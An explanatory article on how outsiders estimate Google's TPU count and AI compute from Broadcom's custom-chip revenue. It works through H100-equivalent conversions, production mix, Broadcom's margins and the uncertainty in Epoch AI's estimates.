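# Estimating AI compute from chip suppliers' revenue: what custom-chip supply chains can and cannot show

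## Why do outsiders estimate a company's AI compute from its suppliers' sales?

AI compute is the capacity of specialised chips to do the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Companies fill data centres with hundreds of thousands of these chips, which are called AI chips, accelerators or GPUs. AI developers use them for research, to train models and to run the finished models for customers, according to *AI Chip Users*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. A developer with more compute can train larger models and serve more people, so governments and researchers want to know who has how much. Some export rules already depend on such figures. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* cites a US licensing policy for Nvidia's H200 chip under which exports to China must not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers.

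Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, is the company whose chips are easiest to count. It reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, and journalists and analysts have collected prices for its products for years. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million newer Blackwell chips outside China. No other chip company has disclosed as much, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales dataset.

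A custom AI chip is an accelerator that a company designs for its own use. The two large programmes are Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium; Meta and Microsoft have much smaller ones. Until the end of 2025, Google was the only owner of TPUs. It ran its own services on them and rented capacity to cloud customers, so TPUs had no open market price, and Google does not disclose how many it has. Its parent company, Alphabet, publishes its capital expenditure, which rose from $52 billion in 2024 to between $91 billion and $93 billion in 2025. However, Alphabet does not consistently separate AI spending from the rest.

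However, Google buys the finished chips from Broadcom, an American chip designer that reports its AI revenue every quarter. That revenue includes Google's undisclosed purchases. Outsiders estimate Google's share of it, then divide by an estimated price per chip to estimate how many chips Google bought.

### From Google's design to Google's data centre

Google's engineers first design the TPU's architecture. Google pays for this stage itself, and the only published accounts are those of its parent company, Alphabet. Broadcom then does the physical design, turning the architecture into a layout that a factory can make. In its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator, Broadcom describes this business as a platform on which customers combine logic, memory, processor cores and high-speed data links in one package. It calls the resulting AI chips XPUs and builds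 them to each customer's specifications.

Broadcom also places and pays for the manufacturing orders at TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer. TSMC makes the silicon wafers that carry the logic die, the part of the chip that does the computing, then mounts the die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a packaging process called CoWoS. TSMC is a listed company, and estimators use its disclosures about packaging revenue to judge what this step costs. The memory comes from other companies, which publish their own accounts. Epoch AI's cost model treats wafers, memory, packaging, circuit board and final testing as costs to Broadcom, which recovers them, plus a profit, in the price Google pays.

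Broadcom records revenue when it delivers the hardware to its immediate customer. A chip vendor's immediate customer can be a server assembler rather than the company that will run the chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. For most Broadcom products, title passes to the customer in Penang, Malaysia, and the goods travel on from there, according to a filing note reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*. If TPUs follow that pattern, Broadcom books its revenue before the chips leave South-East Asia. Assemblers build the chips into servers and racks, and the publicly listed ones report revenue from that work in their own accounts. Google then installs the racks, which can take weeks or months. Alphabet's capital expenditure combines Google's spending on chips, assembly and buildings.

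Google also pays Broadcom for things other than TPUs. In April 2026, Broadcom disclosed a long-term agreement to develop and supply future TPU generations, and a second agreement, running up to 2031, to supply networking and other components for Google's AI racks. An estimator has to subtract the revenue from the second agreement before using the rest to estimate the number of chips.

Broadcom is a design partner and has no leading-edge chip factory. Morningstar's *Broadcom Inc* classes it as primarily "fabless", meaning that it leaves fabrication to other companies. The factories it does own make radio filters for phones and some lasers, while TSMC produced about 95% of Broadcom's wafers in fiscal 2025, according to Medici List's summary of the annual report. The TPUs that Epoch AI loosely describes as "manufactured by Broadcom" are the ones Broadcom ordered from TSMC and sold.

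Through 2025, Broadcom was the only seller in the TPU supply chain and Google the only buyer, but both have since changed. *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, told analysts the company hoped to speed up deliveries of the newest TPU, called Ironwood or v7, to the AI developer Anthropic as well as to Google. Three months earlier, Tan had acknowledged that Broadcom was losing part of the TPU work as Google spread its orders over more suppliers, according to research by the investment bank Macquarie that the Taiwanese outlet TechNews covered in *博通坦言 TPU 丟單，客戶 Google 朝供應商多元化發展* (2026). Broadcom's TPU revenue therefore now includes sales to Anthropic and leaves out some of Google's TPU spending.

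Amazon's chips pass through the same stages, but outsiders can infer less about them from suppliers' sales. Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs develops Trainium with support from design partners such as Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its dataset on chip components. Those partners reportedly earn far less from Trainium than Broadcom earns from the TPU. For Trainium2, Epoch AI relies mainly on a count that Amazon published.

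### A common unit for unlike chips

A plain count of chips is a poor measure of compute, because one model can do several times the work of another. Estimators therefore convert every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The conversion takes the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second at its rated peak and divides it by the H100's figure, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives as 1,979 trillion:

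H100e = number of chips × (rated 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion)

A TPU v7 is rated at roughly 4,600 trillion operations per second, about 2.3 times the H100's 1,979 trillion. One million TPU v7s therefore equal about 2.3 million H100e, the example Epoch AI uses in *AI Chip Sales*. Amazon's Trainium2 has about two thirds of the H100's rating, so a million of them equal about 670,000 H100e. Two fleets with the same number of chips can thus differ more than threefold in compute.

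Epoch AI uses chips' 8-bit ratings because it understands that AI companies now widely use 8-bit number formats for both training and running models. For chips without an 8-bit mode, it uses the 16-bit rating.

H100e is based on a chip's rated peak arithmetic speed. It does not account for how much memory the chip has, how fast data moves in and out of that memory, or how good the software is, so an H100e of one chip can be more useful for a given job than an H100e of another. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. Running a finished model often depends more on memory speed. The unit also leaves out networking, so a hundred thousand chips in one well-connected cluster count the same as a hundred thousand scattered over fifty sites, although only the cluster is suited to a single very large training run. Because the rating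 is a peak, H100e also does not measure utilisation, the fraction of that peak that real programs achieve.

### Produced, sold, owned, operational, used

Public discussion often runs together five quantities, and the gaps between them amount to millions of chips.

- Chips produced are the units that have come out of packaging and testing. Some wait in stock. At the end of 2025 Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory, about 30% of its recent quarterly sales, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership dataset.
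- Chips sold are those that a supplier has delivered and booked as revenue. Worldwide sales had reached roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025.
- Owned compute consists of the chips a company has bought, whoever runs programs on them. Epoch AI credits every TPU delivered through 2025 to Google, including those that Google rented to others. It does not explicitly subtract retired chips, so its "owned" figures are closer to cumulative purchases.
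- Operational compute consists of chips that are installed and running. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, by the reckoning in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The one-quarter lag is an assumption; the true figure is uncertain.
- Used compute is what a particular developer has at its disposal, rented or not. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, at 1.58 million H100e in December 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

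Supplier revenue is direct evidence of chips sold. Estimating any of the other four categories requires further evidence or assumptions. The categories also overlap. For example, a TPU that Anthropic rents from Google counts as Google's in a table of owners and as Anthropic's in a table of users, so adding the two tables would count it twice.

### The estimators

Epoch AI publishes the most detailed open estimates. In 2026 it released three linked datasets on chip sales, owners and users, the last of them in September. Each builds on published financial figures, company statements and outside research. Their models draw thousands of random values for the uncertain inputs to produce a median and a 90% interval. In the sales dataset, the top of most intervals is about twice the bottom.

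Much of the outside research comes from firms that sell it. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimates chip prices and production volumes. Omdia, another research firm, estimates purchases by customer. It estimated that in 2024 Google bought 169,000 Nvidia Hopper chips and Microsoft bought 485,000. Analysts at banks such as HSBC, UBS and Morgan Stanley forecast the suppliers' sales for investors, which involves estimating how much of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue comes from Google and what profit margin Broadcom earns on it. Outsiders see only the research that the firms or the press make public. Epoch AI relies heavily on this public portion and warns that its own datasets are no substitute for the rest. Agreement between Epoch AI and an analyst is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks, because the analyst's number may be one of Epoch AI's inputs.

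Earlier estimates were rougher. In 2024 Epoch AI took Nvidia's data centre revenue since the start of 2022, $111 billion, subtracted networking revenue, and assumed for simplicity that every chip sold in 2022 was an A100 (the H100's predecessor) and every later one an H100. Dividing by a range of prices gave about 3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI had no revenue model for TPUs, so it relied on two research firms. TechInsights had inferred production volumes from the revenue of Broadcom and of memory sellers, an early form of the method Epoch AI later adopted. SemiAnalysis had reported "millions" of TPUs in data centres that drew more than a gigawatt of power. Epoch AI converted this to the equivalent of about 650,000 H100s, assuming the whole fleet was as energy-efficient as the TPU v4.

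Press reports, such as The Decoder's *Google's TPU chips give it the world's largest AI computing power*, covered an estimate that Google's TPUs were equivalent to at least 600,000 H100s and that Google probably had more AI compute than any other company. That estimate compared chips by their 16-bit ratings, so part of the difference between it and today's figures may come from the change of unit.

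The current figure for Google is far larger. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Google owned around 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total and more than any other company. The five largest American cloud and data centre companies, or hyperscalers, are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Together they held 71% of the compute in the dataset, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Nvidia chips provide most of the compute at the four companies other than Google. At Google, TPUs account for almost 4 million of the 5 million H100e (90% interval: 3.1 to 4.5 million). Epoch AI's estimate of that TPU compute starts from Broadcom's revenue, and Google has published no count of its TPUs to compare with this estimate.

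## How does a supplier's revenue become a number of chips?

Written as a formula, Epoch AI's estimate of how many TPUs Google bought is:

chips = (Broadcom's AI revenue × custom-chip share × Google's share) ÷ average price per chip

TPU generations differ greatly in speed, so a second formula converts the chips into compute:

compute = the sum, over all generations, of (units × H100e per chip)

Broadcom's AI revenue is the only input that comes directly from published accounts. It was $12.2 billion in fiscal 2024 and almost exactly $20 billion in fiscal 2025, which ended on 2 November 2025. The custom-chip share is the part of that revenue that comes from XPUs, which Broadcom's executives have given on earnings calls. Google's share is the part of XPU revenue that comes from Google, which Epoch AI has to infer. Neither company publishes an average price, so Epoch AI calculates one from the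 estimated production cost and profit margin of each TPU generation and the production mix, which is each generation's share of the units made.

An error in any of the first three inputs changes the estimated number of chips by the same percentage. If Google's true share is 10% lower than the estimate, the true number of chips is also 10% lower. The calculation divides by the price, so an estimate 10% above the true price makes the count about 9% too low.

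### Taking out the networking revenue

Broadcom's AI revenue includes networking products as well as XPUs, so the estimator has to subtract networking first. Management has put XPUs at roughly 65% to 70% of AI revenue. For fiscal 2024, that implies XPU sales of $8 billion to $8.5 billion.

The evidence for fiscal 2025 is weaker. Broadcom gave an XPU share of 65% for the third quarter, and Epoch AI applied it to the whole year because it was close to the 2024 share. This gives XPU revenue of $13 billion. If the true share for the year were 70%, XPU revenue would be $14 billion and the chip count almost 8% higher. Failing to exclude networking would raise the starting revenue to $20 billion and overstate the chip count by 54%.

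Revenue has to be divided by a price that covers the same goods. Epoch AI's cost model therefore covers only the TPU module, meaning the packaged chip with its memory, circuit board and power delivery hardware. It excludes networking, a large cost in any real system, because Broadcom counts that revenue separately. Dividing XPU revenue by the price per chip of a complete, networked rack would underestimate the number of chips.

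### Fiscal 2025, worked by hand

Multiplying Broadcom's $20 billion of AI revenue by a custom-chip share of 65% gives $13 billion of custom-chip revenue. Epoch AI attributes about 90% of this, or roughly $12 billion, to Google.

The next step needs an average price. Epoch AI's median estimates are $6,000 for the TPU v5p, $4,100 for the v6e and $12,000 for the v7. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10% of the units were v5p, 80% were v6e and 10% were v7. The average price is then

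(0.10 × $6,000) + (0.80 × $4,100) + (0.10 × $12,000) = $5,080

and $11.7 billion ÷ $5,080 comes to about 2.3 million chips.

Converting these to H100e requires each generation's 8-bit speed. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025) lists peak 16-bit speeds of 459 trillion operations per second for the v5p and 918 trillion for the v6e. Chips usually run twice as many operations per second when the number format is half as wide, which gives 8-bit speeds of 918 and 1,836 trillion. The v7's 4,600 trillion is already an 8-bit rating, as Peddie notes in *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling*. Dividing by the H100's 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion gives 0.46 H100e per chip for the v5p, 0.93 for the v6e and 2.32 for the v7. Using the 16-bit speeds of the v5p and v6e instead would halve their estimated compute.

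| Generation | Share of units (illustrative) | Units | Revenue | H100e per chip | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5p | 10% | 230,000 | $1.4 billion | 0.46 | 107,000 |
| TPU v6e | 80% | 1,843,000 | $7.6 billion | 0.93 | 1,709,000 |
| TPU v7 | 10% | 230,000 | $2.8 billion | 2.32 | 535,000 |
| Total | 100% | 2.3 million | $11.7 billion | | 2.35 million |

Epoch AI publishes its results by calendar quarter, in a table from a model run of 28 January 2026. The table's totals are about 2.2 million TPUs for 2024 and about 2.35 million for 1 January to 2 November 2025. Broadcom's fiscal 2025 covers that second period plus the last two months of 2024. Epoch AI spreads each fiscal quarter evenly over its days to get calendar quarters, and reversing that step gives about 2.7 million chips, or 2.4 million H100e, for fiscal 2025.

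The hand calculation gives about 400,000 fewer chips than Epoch AI's model but almost the same compute. The close match in compute is partly luck. Both start from nearly the same spending, so the gap in chips comes from the mix of chip types. In Epoch AI's table, about 80% of the units in fiscal 2025 were v6e, as in the example, but only 3% were v7. Another 10% were v5e, an older, cheaper chip at $2,700 that the example leaves out. This mix lowers the average price to about $4,300, so the same money buys more chips.

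### Why the chip count and the compute can move apart

Differences in price per H100e between generations explain the rest. At Epoch AI's median prices, one H100e of compute costs about $4,400 on the v6e, $5,200 on the v7, $12,900 on the v5p and $13,600 on the v5e.

Moving money between the v6e and the v7 therefore changes the number of chips substantially but barely changes the compute. If the v7's share of units in the example rises from 10% to 20% and the v6e's share falls by ten points, the number of chips falls by 13%, to just under 2 million, while the compute falls by less than 2%. If the v5p gains those ten points instead, the number of chips falls by only 4%, but the compute falls by 8%.

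A much larger shift of this kind came in January 2026, when Epoch AI revised its TPU model after comments from experts. Epoch assumed a faster switch in production from one generation to the next and lowered some of its estimates of Broadcom's margin. The estimated number of TPUs rose by about 5% and their total cost by about 3%, but the estimated compute rose by 36%, mainly because the revised model allocated more of the money to the v6e and less to older chips.

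In the most recent figures, compute grew faster than the number of chips because more of Google's chips were powerful ones. Somala and You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second, while the compute in those shipments doubled to 2 million H100e. The rounded figures give 2.5 H100e per chip, up from about 2.1 a quarter earlier. Since the v7 has only 2.3, either rounding inflated the ratio or the shipments included a newer chip.

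The price formula can also be run backwards on these figures, from chip count to revenue. Broadcom's AI revenue for its third fiscal quarter of 2026 was $16.7 billion, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*, and the company expected $21.7 billion in the next. At $12,000 each, 800,000 TPUs would cost $9.6 billion, or 57% of the $16.7 billion, compared with 58.5% (65% × 90%) in the fiscal 2025 calculation. This checks only the arithmetic, because Epoch AI's TPU model starts from Broadcom's revenue. The price may also have changed, and the two sources may cover different three-month periods. Epoch AI's *AI chips* dates the latest update of the sales dataset to 24 November 2026, so the quarterly counts from January are no longer its latest figures for 2025.

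### Shares of units and shares of revenue

A production mix can be given as shares of units or shares of revenue, and the two differ whenever the chips' prices differ. In the example, the v7 makes up 10% of units but 24% of revenue, while the v6e makes up 80% of units and 65% of revenue.

Suppose an analyst reports that the v5p, v6e and v7 brought in 10%, 80% and 10% of Google's TPU spending, and an estimator takes these for shares of units. The estimator computes the same average price of $5,080 and arrives at 2.3 million chips. The correct method is to split the money first and divide each part by its own price:

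- $1.17 billion ÷ $6,000 = 195,000 v5p
- $9.36 billion ÷ $4,100 = 2,283,000 v6e
- $1.17 billion ÷ $12,000 = 97,500 v7

The correct total is nearly 2.6 million chips, 12% more than the estimator's figure. The error is proportionally much larger for the v7, where the estimator counted 230,000 chips but there were fewer than 100,000.

The error from confusing shares of units with shares of revenue grows as an expensive new chip replaces an older one. Revenue of $11.7 billion corresponds to about 1.45 million chips if v6e and v7 each make up half of the units, but 1.9 million, almost a third more, if each makes up half of the revenue.

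Published labels do not always show whether a share is of units or of revenue. Epoch AI's TPU model uses shares of units and divides revenue by a weighted average price. For AMD's chips, Epoch AI's documentation describes multiplying total revenue by each chip type's "production share" to find the revenue from that type. That step is correct only if the number is a share of revenue, as another part of the documentation labels it.

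Nvidia's accounts make much of this unnecessary because they split data centre revenue into compute and networking. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, compute accounted for $102.3 billion out of $115.3 billion, so an outsider can estimate how many chips Nvidia sold without knowing a custom-chip share or a customer's share. Nvidia's management also comments on how revenue splits between chip generations. In the quarter that ended in April 2025, for example, Blackwell chips brought in nearly 70% of data centre compute revenue. Epoch AI can divide that revenue by a Blackwell price without first guessing how many units of each generation Nvidia shipped. Some estimation is still needed, because a small part of compute revenue, which Epoch AI puts at 1% to 5%, comes from software and cloud services, and some of the rest pays for server parts around the chips. Even so, Epoch AI is more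 confident in its Nvidia estimates than in those for any other chip designer, partly because Nvidia has disclosed counts to compare them with.

### From single numbers to a range

The calculation by hand uses one value for each input. Epoch AI's model instead uses Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for the uncertain inputs in each run. These inputs are revenue, manufacturing costs, margins and the production mix. The model then rescales the shares in the mix to add up to 100% and divides revenue by price as before.

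Each run produces one possible number of chips. The median is the middle value of all the runs, and the 90% interval is the range that remains after removing the lowest 5% and the highest 5%. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI's median for the v6e was about 729,000 chips, with an interval from 563,000 to 921,000. For the v7 it was about 51,000, with an interval from 24,000 to 78,000. The v7's interval is much wider relative to its median because the chip had only just entered production, and a change of a few percentage points in its share of the mix could double or halve the estimate. Epoch AI leaves these results unrounded only to make sums more accurate, and asks readers not to take them as precise.

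Epoch AI estimates that a v7 costs Broadcom between $4,600 and $5,500 to make, and that Broadcom's margin is between 50% and 65%. The lowest cost with the lowest margin gives a price of $9,200, and the highest cost with the highest margin gives $15,700. Epoch AI's price range is narrower, from $9,800 to $14,700, because few random draws in its simulation have both an extreme cost and an extreme margin.

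Since January 2026, Epoch AI has modelled TPU prices as lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the price follows a bell curve. The uncertainty is symmetric in ratios rather than dollars, so a price is as likely to be at least 1.2 times the median as it is to be at most the median divided by 1.2. For example, the v7 has a median price of $12,000, and dividing or multiplying that by about 1.22 gives the two ends of its range. A lognormal price also cannot be negative. Epoch AI said it made the change because the price-performance of chips changes exponentially over time. The effect on its medians and intervals was minor.

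### How errors combine

Lognormal quantities have a further convenience, which is that dividing one by another gives a third, so the combined uncertainty can be worked out on paper. Suppose Google had spent $12 billion on v7s and nothing else. At $12,000 each, that is 1 million chips. Analysts' estimates of Google's actual spending in 2025 run from $11 billion to $13 billion, a factor of about 1.09 in either direction. The price range corresponds to a factor of 1.22. Treat both as 90% intervals and assume that the errors are independent, so that a mistake about spending says nothing about the mistake in the price. The factors then combine through the squares of their logarithms:

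ln(combined factor) = √[(ln 1.09)² + (ln 1.22)²], which gives a combined factor of about 1.24

The interval runs from about 810,000 to 1.24 million chips. It is only slightly wider than the price range alone would make it, because the larger error dominates when errors combine in this way. Knowing Google's spending exactly would only shrink the factor from 1.24 to 1.22. In this example, at least, a better price figure would improve the estimate far more than a better revenue figure.

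The estimate can be further off if the errors in spending and price are linked. For example, a single mistaken report might make the spending look too high and the price too low. Spending of $13 billion at $9,800 a chip gives 1.33 million chips, while the opposite errors, $11 billion at $14,700 a chip, give 750,000.

Errors shared across quarters and chip generations matter more in practice. If four equal quarters each had an independent error of 20%, some would be too high and others too low, and the error in the annual total would be about 10%. Errors in Broadcom's margin don't cancel this way, because the margin affects the price of every TPU. If the true margin was 50% and the estimate was 60%, each chip sold for 20% less than estimated, and the same money bought 25% more chips in every quarter and generation to which the mistake applied. The 2.3 million chips in the worked example would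 become 2.9 million, and adding more quarters would not reduce the error.

However, this kind of error cancels out in a growth rate. If the counts for two successive quarters are both 20% too low, their ratio is still right. So the estimate that TPU shipments grew by 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026 is less sensitive to a wrong margin than the figure of 800,000 chips, provided the margin was the same in both quarters.

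Simulations can represent links between uncertain inputs if the modeller builds them in. Epoch AI's work on AI developers needed figures for Anthropic's cloud spending in 2024 and 2025. Both came from reporting by The Information, so Epoch sampled them with a correlation of 0.5, meaning that when one was high, the other tended to be high too. Errors in the rows of the chip sales table are also linked, which matters when adding them up. Within a quarter, a larger share for the v7 means a smaller one for the v6e, which pushes their errors in opposite directions, while an error in revenue or margin pushes both the same way. Adding the lower bounds and the upper bounds of the two chips' 90% intervals therefore does not produce a 90% interval for the total.

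### What lies outside the interval

A 90% interval from a simulation reflects only the uncertainty in the inputs the modeller chose to vary, over the ranges the modeller chose. If some XPU revenue paid for engineering work rather than finished chips, and the model had no input for this, every run would count too many TPUs. The interval would then be too high, and adding more runs would not correct it.

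In the January 2026 revision, new assumptions, chiefly about the mix, changed the estimate of TPU compute by a factor of 1.36, with no new information about Broadcom's revenue. The upper end of a typical interval in the sales dataset is about 1.5 times the median, so a change of this size covers most of the distance from the median to a typical upper limit. The earlier interval may well have been wide enough to include the new median.

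The simulation also cannot detect mistakes in its own code. While rewriting its models that month, Epoch AI found that its Nvidia program used higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended, which made its estimate of the number of chips too low. Fixing the bug pushed the estimate of H100 and H200 shipments above the number Nvidia had apparently disclosed. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, and the total ended up almost where it had started. Nvidia's disclosure served as an outside check on both the program and the prices, but the TPU model has no such check.

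## How well are chip prices and the mix of chip generations known?

Epoch AI estimates the price of each TPU generation from Broadcom's production cost and gross margin, the fraction of the selling price left after that cost. It estimates the production cost with a bill of materials, which lists a chip's parts and production steps with a cost for each.

### What a TPU costs to make

The list has four entries: the logic die, the high-bandwidth memory, the packaging and the auxiliary parts. TSMC charges for logic by the wafer, so a die costs the wafer's price divided by the number of working dies on it. For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area A, a standard approximation is

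dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

The number of complete dies on a wafer is approximately the wafer's area divided by the die's area, minus the incomplete dies around the edge. A wafer 300 mm across has room for about 64 dies of 800 mm². If the wafer costs $18,000 and 60% of the dies work (the yield), the 38 good ones cost about $475 each. Epoch AI takes wafer prices from published reports and die sizes from industry analysts, and assumes a yield for each die size and manufacturing process.

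The memory estimate multiplies a chip's memory capacity by a price per gigabyte, generally between $10 and $20. The packaging estimate combines TSMC's packaging revenue with reports of how TSMC divides its packaging capacity among customers. The auxiliary costs cover the power delivery hardware, the circuit board, and the assembly and testing of the finished module.

The table breaks down the cost of a TPU v7. Its inputs are illustrative except for the memory capacity, 192 GB. The total falls within Epoch's range for the chip, $4,600 to $5,500.

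| Part of a TPU v7 | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Two dies at about $475 | $950 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 192 GB at $15 per GB | $2,880 |
| Packaging | Round figure | $700 |
| Auxiliary parts | Round figure | $500 |
| Total | | $5,030 |

On these figures, memory is more than half the cost, and its price affects the total much more than the yield does. Raising the yield from 60% to 80% would save about $240 per chip, or 5%. Raising the memory price from $15 to $20 per gigabyte would add $960, or 19%. Moving from the bottom to the top of the general price range, $10 to $20 per gigabyte, would alone change the v7's cost by about $1,900, twice the width of Epoch's whole range. The estimate therefore depends on a more exact price for the type of memory the v7 uses.

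Epoch AI has tried the same method, which is the main one for TPUs, on Nvidia's B200, whose prices are better documented. The bill of materials came to about $6,400, which at a gross margin of 75% to 80% implied a price of $25,000 to $32,000. This was somewhat below the other available figures. Nvidia's chief executive had said the chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000, and HSBC put a closely related product, which includes a share of a companion processor, at $30,000 to $35,000 per GPU. Epoch considered the method less credible than reported prices, especially without knowing Nvidia's margin on the B200, and did not rely on it for that chip.

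### Broadcom's margin

The price of a chip is its cost divided by (1 minus the margin). Broadcom charges 2 times what the chip costs to make at a margin of 50%, and 2.86 times the cost at 65%. Going from the bottom of this range to the top raises the estimated price by 43% and cuts the estimated number of chips by 30%.

Epoch AI's margin range of 50% to 65% covers the years after fiscal 2023 and rests mostly on remarks by Broadcom executives to analysts. In the earliest of these, from March 2024, Tan said custom chips could earn a margin "similar to our corporate gross margin", which was then about 75%. A 75% margin on a whole v7 would mean a price of four times its cost, or about $20,000.

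But Tan was talking about only the logic part of the chip. In the fuller exchange in Insider Monkey's *Broadcom Inc. (NASDAQ:AVGO) Q1 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*, he said that this part could earn the corporate margin, but that Broadcom could not justify adding the same margin to memory it buys from others. The accelerator as a whole therefore earns a lower margin. In December 2025, Kirsten Spears, then chief financial officer, said Broadcom was "passing through" the cost of the memory, according to AlphaStreet's *Broadcom Inc (AVGO) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

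Suppose Broadcom earns a 75% margin on every part of the v7 in the table except the memory, which it sells at cost. The other parts cost $2,150 and would sell for $8,600. Adding $2,880 of memory brings the price to $11,480 and the margin on the whole chip down to 56%. Tan's 75% is therefore compatible with the investment bank UBS's estimate of a 55% margin on XPUs.

Broadcom's later statements suggest a similar margin. During 2025 its executives repeatedly said that XPUs had lower margins than the company as a whole, and hinted that they were also below those of its semiconductor business, which were in the mid to high 60s. When an analyst suggested early in 2026 that the XPU margin had fallen to 45–50%, Tan firmly disagreed, saying that yields and costs had improved and that the AI business's margin would be "fairly consistent" with the rest of semiconductors. Epoch AI took this to mean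 roughly 60–65%. In June, Spears again described TPUs as lower-margin products and said AI networking had "very rich margins", according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*.

Executives have an interest in reassuring investors about margins, but Broadcom's two most recent reported quarters allow a rough check against the accounts. Semiconductor revenue in the second fiscal quarter of 2026 was $15.0 billion at a gross margin of about 70%, or $10.5 billion of gross profit. In the third quarter it was $20.8 billion at about 67%, or $13.9 billion, according to Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the September call. (Amie Thuener, the new chief financial officer, first gave the margin as 76% but later corrected herself.) The extra $5.8 billion of revenue therefore brought in about $3.4 billion of gross profit, a margin of 59%.

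Nearly all of that extra revenue came from XPUs. Networking made up almost 40% of AI revenue in the second quarter, and XPUs made up 73% in the third, so XPU sales rose from about $6.5 billion to $12.2 billion while everything else in the segment stayed near $8.5 billion. If margins on the individual products didn't change, Broadcom's margin on XPUs was roughly 59%. Because the two published margins are rounded, it could be anywhere from 56% to 62%. This estimate covers XPUs for all customers, and Google may pay a different price from the others, but it still makes the bottom of Epoch's range look unlikely for 2026.

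### Where other price estimates agree

Epoch AI compares its prices with those of an unnamed semiconductor research firm and, for the v7, with two other figures.

| Generation | Epoch AI's estimate of production cost | Epoch AI's median price | Research firm's price | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | $950 to $1,400 | $2,700 | $3,000 | |
| TPU v5p | $2,300 to $2,900 | $6,000 | $6,000 | |
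| TPU v6e | $1,600 to $1,900 | $4,100 | $4,000 | |
| TPU v7 | $4,600 to $5,500 | $12,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 (The Information), $13,000 (an analyst) |

The research firm's prices differ from Epoch's by 10% or less for the three older chips, but its price for the v7 is a third lower.

Broadcom's margin gives a reason to doubt the research firm's $8,000 price. If a v7 costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make, selling it for $8,000 would leave a margin of 31% to 43%, below the 45% to 50% that Tan rejected. For a 58% margin at that price, the chip would have to cost only about $3,400 to make, and the memory alone would take up most of that at $15 per gigabyte. The firm may have used early information, since it listed the chip under a former name, v6p. A price of $13,000 would imply a margin of about 61%, which fits the other evidence.

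The dispute over the v7's price hardly affects the estimates for 2025. According to Epoch AI's January 2026 table, Google had spent less than $1 billion on about 80,000 v7s by early November 2025. At $8,000 each, the same money would have bought about 118,000, which would add less than 4% to the compute Google bought in fiscal 2025. In 2026 the v7 became one of Broadcom's main products, so its price matters far more. For example, $9.6 billion buys 1.2 million chips at $8,000 each, 800,000 at $12,000, or 740,000 at $13,000.

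### Working out which chips the factory made

Epoch AI infers the production mix from launch dates, industry reporting and conversations with TPU experts and analysts, and says this estimate depends heavily on the conversations.

Launch dates help estimate when production of each TPU generation began, because Google tends to announce a TPU once production is under way. Google offered cloud customers a preview of the v5e in August 2023, several months after production had reached meaningful volumes. By the time a TPU is generally available, the factory is already making it at full volume. Epoch therefore assumes that each generation's production began before or around its preview date.

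The experts' main contribution is a pattern that Epoch calls "one chip at a time", in which TPU production switches quickly from one generation to the next. Nvidia, by contrast, produces old and new generations side by side for several quarters. Epoch applies the pattern separately to two lines of TPUs that are produced in parallel. The line of cheaper chips, which Google uses mostly to run finished models, went from the v4 to the v5e and then the v6e. The line of larger chips, which have more memory for training, went from the v5p to the v7.

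Launch dates cannot show how production is split between the chip lines. Epoch AI's median estimate for the third quarter of 2024 was 358,000 v5e and 160,000 v5p chips, and no announcement from Google supports or contradicts that ratio. Epoch's own accounts of v5p production also differ. In its methodology, Epoch assumes roughly constant production through fiscal 2025, but its January table shows production falling from 160,000 chips in the third quarter of 2024 to 32,000 in the second quarter of 2025 and none in the third.

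### The revision of January 2026

Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes the revision that raised its estimate of TPU compute by 36% but its estimate of the number of chips by only 5%. The revised estimate places the v5e earlier, phases it out by the end of 2024, and gives the v5p a larger share of 2024 production. The v6e now starts later, in the third quarter of 2024, but becomes the dominant chip by the first quarter of 2025.

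It lowered the estimate of Broadcom's margin from 65–75% to 55–70% for fiscal 2023, and lowered the top of the range from 70% to 65% for later years. At the midpoints of these ranges, the 2023 change reduces estimated chip prices by 20% and raises the estimated number of chips by 25%, but Google bought far fewer TPUs that year. The change for later years reduces prices by about 6% and raises the number of chips by about 6%. The total number of chips rose by only 5.3%, which suggests that the new mix contained more of the expensive chips, partly offsetting the effect of lower margins.

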